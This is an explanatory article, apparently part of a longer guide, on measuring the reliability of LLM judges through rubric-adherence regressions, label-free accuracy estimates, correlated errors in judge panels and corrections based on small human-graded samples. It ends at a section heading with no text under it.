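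They tested four judges on Arena-Hard. For each pair of answers, the judge gave ratings for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and an overall rating, all on a five-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. For comparison $i$, let $o_i$ be the overall rating and $f_{i1},\dots,f_{i5}$ the ratings on the five criteria. A linear regression finds the weights $\beta_j$ that best predict the overall rating from the other five:

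$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i-\hat o_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i-\bar o)^2}.$$

Here $\hat o_i$ is the predicted overall rating, $\bar o$ is the average overall rating and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the overall rating that the criteria don't predict. $R^2$ would be 1 if the judge always combined the criteria with the same weights, and close to 0 if its overall ratings were unrelated to the criteria. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a version with squares and products of the criterion ratings, and used whichever version fitted better. The unexplained share is $1-R^2$.

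| Judge | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 87.4% to 90.5% |

For DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning off, the five criteria explained only about a tenth of the variation in the overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics.

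That may be true, but the regression alone can't establish it. The instructions told the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for the kind of question. A judge that properly gave correctness more weight on mathematics questions and style more weight on writing questions would look erratic in a regression with one set of weights. The software also recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't extract a rating, so any unreadable replies would weaken the link between the criteria and the verdict even if the judge had followed the rubric.

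The regression is more useful for finding framing decisions than for grading judges. An evaluator can look for these decisions by reading the comparisons with the largest prediction errors, such as those where the judge rates answer A higher on every criterion and then chooses B. An evaluator can also test a suspected decision by adding a variable to the regression, such as whether one answer avoids the question. If that variable has a large weight even with the five criteria in the regression, the judge is rewarding or penalising non-answers in a way that the criteria don't capture.

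Feuer and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93, so the five ratings carried little more information than one. The judge may form a general impression and then give every criterion a similar rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. Or the ratings may be similar because good answers are often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* found high correlations between criteria when people scored essays too, and warns that such correlations alone are not evidence of a halo effect. Measuring how much of the correlation comes from the judge would require people to rate the same Arena-Hard answers.

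These statistics also depend on which answers the judge rates, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out for related measures of internal consistency. If the answers are all similar in quality, the ratings vary little, and noise accounts for a larger share of that variation. An evaluator who compares two judges by $R^2$ should therefore use the same answers for both.

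When Feuer and colleagues repeated the regression on the final leaderboard scores, $R^2$ rose to 0.998. They argue that the conversion to a ranking hides the judge's incoherence. Some of the rise is expected, because averaging over 500 questions cancels random variation. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of a framing decision that affects many questions in the same way, so a high $R^2$ on the leaderboard scores isn't evidence that the judge followed the rubric.

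High adherence doesn't guarantee good ratings either. A judge that based all five ratings on length and then averaged them would have an $R^2$ of 1. Developers can also get an $R^2$ of 1 by having the scoring program calculate the overall verdict from the individual ratings with published weights. This stops the judge from adding an unstated consideration to the overall verdict, although one can still affect the individual ratings.

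## Estimating reliability from several judges

A judge that applies every criterion literally, or always picks the longer answer, may give completely consistent verdicts. Comparing them with other judges' verdicts can reveal this tendency, provided the other judges don't share it.

### What disagreement proves

If every answer has one correct verdict, two judges that disagree about an answer can't both be right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that this inference needs no answer key and no assumption about how the judges' errors are related. With pass/fail verdicts, exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement. Two judges that agree on 74% of items have therefore made at least 26 errors per 100 items between them, and their average accuracy is at most 87%.

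The judges' average accuracy could be as low as 13%, if they are both wrong on every item where they agree, so the lower limit isn't useful. To estimate their accuracy rather than just limit its range, an evaluator has to assume something about how often judges make the same mistake.

### Three judges and no answer key

The simplest assumption is that the judges' errors are independent and symmetric. Symmetric means that a judge is as likely to be wrong about an answer that should pass as about one that should fail. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the accuracies of two judges. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

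$$A_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Rescaling the agreement to $r_{12} = 2A_{12} - 1$ turns this into a simple product:

$$r_{12} = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

That is one equation with two unknowns. A third judge adds one unknown and two equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. Multiplying $r_{12}$ by $r_{13}$ and dividing by $r_{23}$ cancels everything except judge 1:

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}.$$

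Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, judges 1 and 3 on 78%, and judges 2 and 3 on 71%. The rescaled values are 0.48, 0.56 and 0.42. For judge 1, 0.48 × 0.56 / 0.42 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so $p_1$ is 0.90. The same steps give 0.80 for judge 2 and 0.85 for judge 3. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses these equations to estimate the accuracy of noisy sources of training labels.

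The square root could also be negative. Judges that were right on only 10%, 20% and 15% of items would produce the same agreements, so the evaluator has to assume that the judges do better than chance. The estimates are also noisy. On 200 items, an agreement of 71% has a standard error of about three points. If that agreement had been 68%, the estimate for judge 1 would have been 0.93.

The formula also assumes that judges are equally likely to err on good and bad answers, but many judges are more lenient than strict. Suppose a fifth of the answers deserve to fail, and each of three judges independently passes half of those by mistake but never fails a good answer. Each judge is right 90% of the time, and each pair agrees on 90% of items. The formula estimates their accuracy at about 95% from that agreement.

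### When judges share mistakes

The first three judges again have true accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85. If their errors are independent, judges 2 and 3 are both wrong on 3% of items. If judges 2 and 3 instead share a weakness and are both wrong on 7.5%, their agreement with each other rises from 71% to 80%, while judge 1's agreement with each of them stays the same.

| | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, shared errors |
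|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Judge 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Judge 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The best judge now has the lowest estimated accuracy. The formula treats all agreement as evidence of accuracy, so the mistakes that judges 2 and 3 share raise their estimates and lower the estimate for judge 1, which doesn't make them. The correlation between the errors of judges 2 and 3 is only about 0.32 in this example, and many real panels exceed that.

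### The Dawid–Skene model

The idea of estimating accuracy without an answer key is much older than language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response is unavailable. Their model gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can handle a judge that is lenient without being strict. The estimation alternates between two steps:

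1. Given the current error rates, calculate the probability of each possible true label for each item.
2. Given those probabilities, re-estimate how often each judge gives each verdict for each true label.

The procedure usually starts with the judges' vote. A judge that often disagrees with the current consensus gets less weight in the next round, and the process repeats until the estimates barely change.

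The standard model still assumes that judges err independently given the true label, so shared mistakes distort its estimates in the same way. It also assumes that each item has a single true label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* applies the standard model with each language model or prompt variant as a separate rater, which is reasonable if the prompts are paraphrases. But if one prompt instructs the judge to pass non-answers and another instructs it to fail them, both verdicts may be correct under their own instructions. The standard model would count one of them as an error, usually the one that fewer judges gave.

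### How independent are real judges?

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much a group of correlated measurements is worth. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\bar\rho$. With a correlation of 0.39, no number of judges is worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

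Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that correlation. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge matched it on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Combining the votes with the Dawid–Skene model instead lowered the match to 70.7%.

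Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested panels made by sampling one judge several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, correlations between the samples' errors were 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

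That last result is a poor test of what voting can add, because the judge was right less than half the time. Even with independent errors, five votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Predicting the accuracy of all the single-model panels gives better evidence. On LLMBar, these predictions were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed independent errors and by 0.8 points when they included the measured correlation. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

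The table compares these panels with three others. The figures for repeated votes assume five votes.

| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Hou and Yang | One Qwen3 judge, repeated | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Yang, Hou and Yang | One MiniMax judge, repeated | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Kohli | Nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
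| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used its panel to check product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a model family therefore provided more new information than adding a prompt.

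*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the three leading models in the last row shared more of their errors than the weaker open-weight models did, although the leading models come from different companies. Each leading model was right on 91% to 93% of 400 answer pairs, and their errors coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. This may be partly because they got only the hardest or most questionable items wrong, but adjusting for how difficult each item was for the weaker models barely changed the correlation among the leading models.

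A panel's accuracy matters as well as its judges' independence. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, but the three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

Ignoring the correlation can also produce false findings. In one test, Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare preferred and rejected answers in samples of 100 pairs. They got a statistically significant result in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

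### Consensus among judges is not agreement with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared agreement among judges, among people, and between the two groups. Five judges and three people each scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
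|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On task quality, which concerns requirements that a rater can verify, the judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement. On the other two criteria, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the human level. An evaluator who saw only the agreement among judges might conclude that they were about as good as human raters on all three criteria.

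Averaging more judges improves agreement with human ratings, up to a limit. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of different sizes, and a single held-out person, with the average of the other two people. On linguistic acceptability, the correlations (converted from the angles they report) are about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for five and a projected 0.40 for an unlimited number of similar judges, compared with 0.43 for the held-out person. The remaining gap is small, but averaging should have removed nearly all of the panel's random variation, while the single person's ratings still contain theirs. The gap therefore probably reflects a difference in what the judges and the people were rating.

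### Estimating the risk on a single verdict

A panel's average accuracy doesn't tell an evaluator which verdicts to check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, rank individual verdicts by risk, again without labels. Their judges choose between two answers, A and B, under an original prompt and under changed conditions, such as a swapped order or a stricter rubric. Let $p_{ijc}$ be the probability that judge $j$ assigns to A on item $i$ under condition $c$. The model is

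$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ijc}.$$

The left side is zero when the judge is undecided and positive when it favours A. The table uses invented values for one judge under a stricter rubric and adds the terms one at a time.

| Term | Meaning | Value | Running total | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_j q_i$ | The item's quality difference as the panel sees it ($q_i$), times this judge's sensitivity to it ($a_j$) | 1.2 × 1.0 | 1.2 | 77% |
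| $b_j$ | This judge's general leaning towards A | +0.2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| $\delta_c$ | The effect of the stricter rubric on all judges | −0.6 | 0.8 | 69% |
| $\kappa_{jc}$ | This judge's departure from that shared effect | −1.0 | −0.2 | 45% |

The last term, $\varepsilon_{ijc}$, is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. In this example, the stricter rubric makes most judges less sure of A but makes this judge switch to B.

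The risk score combines three signals from the fitted model. It rises when the panel's pooled preference is close to even, when a judge's own probability is uncertain or differs from what the other judges' responses predict, and when changed conditions move the probabilities a lot. HaluEval and MMLU, two of the five benchmarks used to test it, had no changed conditions, so only the first two signals were available there.

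Averaged over the five benchmarks, the score rated a wrong majority verdict as riskier than a correct one 70.2% of the time. The best simpler method, which uses only the panel's average probability, did so 67.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The majority was wrong on about 27% of all items, but on only 14.7% of the half that the score rated safest and 17.4% of the half that the simpler method rated safest. The score's ranking is therefore useful for deciding which verdicts a person should review first, although even the safest half contains many errors.

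The score can flag a unanimous mistake. On one item from Chatbot Arena, all 17 judges preferred the answer that the human rater had rejected, but the score marked their verdict as risky because the verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

The model has two limits for studying framing decisions. First, Ba and colleagues define $q_i$ as the panel's consensus, not as correctness, so it will include any preference for non-answers that all the judges share. Second, $\delta_c$ shifts every item in the same direction, towards A or towards B. A rule against non-answers affects only the items that contain one, and the non-answer may be A on one item and B on the next. Those effects would largely cancel in $\delta_c$ and end up in the unexplained term. An evaluator who suspects that a particular decision matters would need to add a term for the items it affects. The evidence on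 changed rubrics is also thin, because only the two smallest benchmarks included them, with 83 and 40 test items.

### Why a shared framing stays hidden

All these methods estimate reliability from differences between judges, so they can't detect a misreading that every judge shares. Suppose three judges read a criterion literally, and each applies that reading correctly to 90% of 200 answers, with independent errors. Each pair agrees on 82% of answers, and the three-judge formula gives an accuracy of 90%. If the benchmark's author intended a different reading, and the two readings give opposite verdicts on 30 of the answers, the judges' true accuracy is 78%. The votes are the same whichever reading the author intended, so no calculation based on them can detect the difference. Adding more judges who read the criterion literally would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

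More elaborate models have the same problem. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates quality from habits that judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and reports up to 26.8% less error than other ways of combining verdicts. For numerical scores, it finds several hidden factors and normally assumes that the one with the strongest shared effect is quality. This works if a bias is weak or limited to some of the judges. But a framing that the whole panel applies can be part of that strongest factor, and the method would then count it as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption may fail.

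Rewording the prompt doesn't make a panel more diverse either. When Kohli gave all nine judges a reworded prompt, the panel was still worth 2.2 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that, on their main set of items, judges with different prompt styles shared errors as often as judges with the same style. But both studies left the judges to interpret the task themselves, instead of instructing some of them to adopt a different interpretation.

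### Assigning framings to judges

An evaluator can create the missing disagreement on purpose by having judges grade under different readings. It is safest to run every judge under both the literal and the purposive reading. If one model gets only the literal reading and another only the purposive one, any difference between their verdicts could come from the model or from the reading. Ba and colleagues did something similar on their two smallest benchmarks, where each of five judges graded every item under three rubrics and in both orders, for 30 verdicts per item.

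If that costs too much, the evaluator can draw the readings at random for each item, so that any two judges sometimes have the same reading and sometimes different ones. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ be the rescaled agreement of one pair of judges in those two situations. If a fraction $c$ of the items is contested, then $r_{\text{diff}} = (1-2c)\,r_{\text{same}}$, so

$$c = \tfrac12\left(1-\frac{r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}}\right).$$

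If two judges are each 90% accurate under the reading they are given, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items when they have the same reading. If 15% of items are contested, they agree on 72.4% when their readings differ. The rescaled values are 0.64 and 0.448, and the formula returns 0.15, which matches the contested share. Because the formula compares the same two judges under matching and differing readings, mistakes they usually share don't bias the result, as long as those mistakes are equally common on contested and uncontested items.

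The estimate needs a lot of data. With 100 items in each situation, the gap of 9.6 points has a standard error of about six points for a single pair of judges. Four judges make six pairs, which reduces the error, but for a small benchmark it is probably worth paying for every judge to use both readings.

Judges must also follow the reading they are given. Alloula and colleagues found that many judges don't when a policy conflicts with what they learned in training, and such a judge would make $c$ look too small. Testing each judge on the sets of direct answers, non-answers and false controls before the main run can show whether it follows the reading.

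The evaluator should then keep the two groups of verdicts separate. A majority vote across both groups would decide each contested item by how many judges had each reading, and the resulting score would correspond to neither reading. The evaluator should examine the items where the verdicts split by assigned reading. Even this design can reveal the effect of a framing decision only if someone has thought to vary it.

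## What tests without human graders cannot show

A judge can be wrong about many of a benchmark's answers and still give the same verdicts on every rerun, whatever order the answers are in, and agree with the rest of its panel, as long as its mistakes are consistent. Known-answer tests can catch such mistakes, but only the kinds that someone thought to write a case for. To measure how often a judge is wrong on the benchmark itself, an evaluator needs correct verdicts from another source, usually people.

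### Consistent judges that are wrong

*Reliability without Validity* compared about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges with the labels of three benchmarks. The MT-Bench labels show which answer human experts preferred. The JudgeBench labels show which answer is objectively correct in each of 350 pairs, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

On MT-Bench, the judges Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had rerun reliability scores of 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet each favoured one answer position. Every pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen chose one position 69% of the time and Gemini 62.5%.

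Swapping the answers reveals this bias without human labels, so these two judges show the weakness of reruns, not of label-free tests in general. The JudgeBench results are a better guide to what swapping can and can't detect.

| Judge | Rerun reliability | Verdicts that change when the order is swapped | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 81.2% |
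| Kimi K2.5 | 0.901 | 12.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 64.5% |

The paper reports all three measures for 17 judges. Ranking the judges by how rarely they reverse a verdict in the swap test gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (correlation 0.89). Rerun reliability correlates with accuracy at only 0.35, or 0.62 without Qwen 3 8B. The swap test is therefore a good way to choose between judges, at least when the questions have right answers.

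Swapping the order of the two answers is a poor way to estimate how often a judge is wrong. When GPT-5.4 reverses its choice, one of its two verdicts is right, so the reversals account for only about 5 points of its 19% error rate. On about 14% of pairs, it must have chosen the wrong answer in both orders. The study switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so GPT-5.4 may do better in normal use, but its errors would be just as hard to find by swapping.

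*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a wider gap with two small judges. GPT-2, an old and very weak model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge rated it three times with the same rubric.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
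| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge agreed less with people. The two judges' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with the human scores, so comparing only the judges would have made them look more accurate than they were. Few benchmarks use judges this small or answers this bad, and the gap is probably a different size for current models. Having mostly answers of about equally poor quality could also have lowered the correlations, but it wouldn't explain the overrating.

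### How much of the kappa gap comes from chance?

*Reliability without Validity* attributes the 34-to-41-point gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to chance agreement. It gives the example of a judge with 85% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.48.

Correcting for chance agreement can't by itself explain the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48. With three possible verdicts and a chance agreement of one third, as the paper assumes, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement of about 65%. The two figures probably cover different items, since the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Zheng and colleagues found almost the same drop for GPT-4 on this benchmark, from 85% agreement without ties to 66% with them.

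Roughly half of the gap probably comes from ties and half from chance. RewardBench has no ties, and its average gap is only about 10 points, which is what correcting for chance should give when two labels are equally common and agreement is near 90%. Whether a slight advantage counts as a win is a framing decision, and here it affects the judge's measured quality as much as correcting for chance does.

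### Questions the judge can't answer itself

*No Free Labels*, an earlier study first released in 2025, identified one situation in which judges are likely to be wrong. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers for the study. Human annotators then graded 1,200 model answers to these and to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. The judges had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement (kappa) with the human grades.

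| What the judge received | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer as the reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Every judge's verdict was already a majority vote over five runs, so more runs would have helped little. Without a reliable reference, GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, and its own wrong answers made its judgments worse.

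Correct references largely solved the problem, and people didn't have to write them. On the same questions, references that GPT-4o wrote and people checked worked almost as well (average kappa 0.61 over all the judges) as human-written ones (0.69). People do need to check them, because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Checking one reference per question takes much less work than grading every answer, because the same reference works for every candidate model.

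### Judging research proposals

Some tasks have no reference answer to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

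The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while most others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

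One cause was a framing decision. The rubric told graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question behind it. The models had the same rubric, but Baig and colleagues found that they still gave too much weight to how well the proposals answered the question when both answered the same one. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as its overall 60%, the model was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question, compared with about half for guessing. Hiding the question from the models raised their accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

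A consistency check would not have found this error, because always preferring the proposal closest to the question is a perfectly coherent rule.

### Where judges match or beat people

Human graders make mistakes too, and the relevant comparison is often with the graders a developer could hire. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of setting up a judge, using five models and four expert-graded benchmarks. Giving the judge one rubric and asking for one score worked best. In several cases, this setup was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, and it took less than a thousandth of the time and money. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria consistently gave worse results.

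This is a strong reason to use a judge instead of non-experts for tasks like these. Developers still need experts, since expert grades showed that the judge was accurate. But they need far fewer expert grades to check a judge than to score a whole benchmark.

### What a small labelled sample can do

Suppose people grade some of the answers that a judge has already graded. Their grades give two measures of the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge will pass

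$$q = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

of all answers. Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\theta = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

The table applies it to a judge that passes 60% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9.

| Specificity | Calculation | True pass rate |
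|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 62.5% |

The same published score can therefore mean that half or nearly two thirds of the answers are good. The correction is impossible if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then passes good and bad answers equally often.

The corrected estimate can also be less precise than one that uses only the human grades. In the middle row, if people grade a random 200 answers and the judge alone grades another 1,000, the human grades estimate the pass rate with a standard error of 3.5 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.1 points, because the formula uses the human grades only to measure the judge's errors and leaves out how many of the 200 answers people passed. A method that uses all the data together lowers the standard error to about 2.7 points, which is as precise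 as grading 340 answers by hand. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from this judge could only make the estimate as precise as 400 human grades.

A judge's error rates can also differ between candidate models. In the ranking example with two invented models, a lenient judge gives Model A 70% and Model B 64%, but their true pass rates are 55% and 60% if non-answers should fail. The judge's specificity is 67% on A's answers and 90% on B's, because A gives more of the non-answers that the judge wrongly passes. An evaluator who pools the labels from both models gets a specificity of 78% and corrected scores of 61% for A and 54% for B, which still wrongly ranks A above B.

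Applying the same correction to every model cannot change their ranking if the judge is better than chance, because the model with the higher observed score still gets the higher corrected score. Correcting a ranking requires separate labels for each model, or at least separate error rates for the kinds of answer that the judge gets wrong.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

With few human grades, the estimates of sensitivity and specificity are uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the grades to set a plausible range for each error rate, which narrows as more grades are added. It then looks for the combination of true rate and error rates that best fits all the data, keeping each error rate within its range.

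In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, setting bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that set none. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and setting separate bounds for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human grades.

The ranges for the judge's error rates can be wrong, and collecting more judge verdicts won't correct them. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values causes a bias that no amount of data removes. When failures are rare, it matters most to know how often the judge fails good answers. At a true failure rate of 5%, an error in that rate biases the result 19 times as much as an equal error in how often the judge catches bad answers, because there are 19 good answers for every bad one.

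Grouping answers by the judge's confidence may not help with framing decisions, since a judge can confidently apply the wrong reading. An evaluator who suspects a particular decision could instead group answers by whether that decision affects them. For example, if the decision is how to score non-answers, people could grade 50 non-answers and 150 other answers, calculate an error rate for each group, and average the two rates, weighted by each group's share of all the answers.

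### Separating a general shift from noise

A judge that scores every answer two points lower than people do will almost never give the same score as they do, but it will rank the answers in the same order. An agreement rate can't distinguish this judge from one that scores at random. In *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose a regression that can tell them apart. It predicts each score from who graded the answer, which model wrote it and which question it answers. It can also include combinations of these factors, for example to test whether a judge favours answers from its own model family.

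All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method and aren't evidence about real judges. In one, the regression shows that people gave higher scores than the judges throughout. This difference pushed an agreement statistic below zero, and agreement is substantially higher after subtracting each grader's general leniency.

For a framing decision, the useful term is a combination of grader and type of answer. With pass/fail verdicts, let $\pi$ be the probability of a pass, let $J$ be 1 for the judge and 0 for people, and let $X$ be 1 for a non-answer and 0 otherwise:

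$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 J + \beta_2 X + \beta_3 JX.$$

Suppose people and the judge both pass 80% of ordinary answers, but people pass 20% of non-answers and the judge passes 90%. Then $\beta_1$ is 0 because the judge is no more lenient than people on ordinary answers, and $\beta_3$ is 3.6, a very large effect. If a tenth of the answers are non-answers, the overall pass rates are 81% for the judge and 74% for people. A regression without the last term would attribute that difference to general leniency, and an evaluator might then make the judge stricter on every answer, including the 90% on which it was already as strict as people.

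### Human labels carry a framing too

The regression shows where a judge's verdicts differ from people's, but not which verdicts are right. Dubois and colleagues treat the human scores as a form of ground truth, and the correction formula is based on the same assumption. Its "true pass rate" is the rate at which these particular people, following their particular instructions, would pass the answers.

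Model A's 30 contested answers show that a corrected score depends on the instructions human graders receive before labeling, even when the calculation is right. If the graders read the criterion literally, they pass those answers, a literal judge has a specificity of 100%, and the corrected score is 70%. If the instructions tell them to fail non-answers, the same judge has a specificity of 67%, and the corrected score is 55%.

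Human labels also depend on framing decisions. *No Free Labels* instructed its graders to mark a whole answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, a strict reading of partial compliance. The study then excluded the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no consensus or weren't sure. Its figures therefore show how well judges agree with strict graders on answers with a clear verdict. That is sensible to measure, but the same exclusions would probably remove a benchmark's contested items.

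The choice of labels can also change which judge looks best. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench's preference labels and 20th on JudgeBench's correctness labels. Some of that difference in rank is noise, since the 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench were within 14 points of one another. But a judge that predicts people's preferences well can still be poor at recognising correct answers.

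Disagreement among experts also comes partly from framing. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, the researchers in the TASTE study agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues looked for the reasons in transcripts of the researchers' discussions. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and there was no mistake to correct. In 23%, they had different expectations about what would work, which only doing the research could settle.

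More reading time might have prevented some of these disagreements. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The paper's schedule matches this, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. More time would probably reduce misreadings, but people who value novelty differently could still disagree.

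Human labels can show that a judge has broken a rule, but not which of two defensible rules the benchmark should use. If most graders favor one rule, that shows only that it is more popular.

Popularity is the right standard, however, for benchmarks meant to measure what people prefer. If a score is supposed to predict which answers users will choose, and most users reject non-answers, then non-answers should lose. Developers still have to decide whose preferences count. Patients and pharmacists, for example, might well disagree about an answer that gives correct storage advice but doesn't say how long the drug keeps.

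Reading real answers can also change what a benchmark's author wants. Someone who wrote "makes no false claim about X" may never have imagined an answer about a different drug, but on seeing one may know at once that it should fail. Human review helps with framing decisions in this way, but the person responsible for what the score means still has to make them, however many graders there are.

### When people still need to grade

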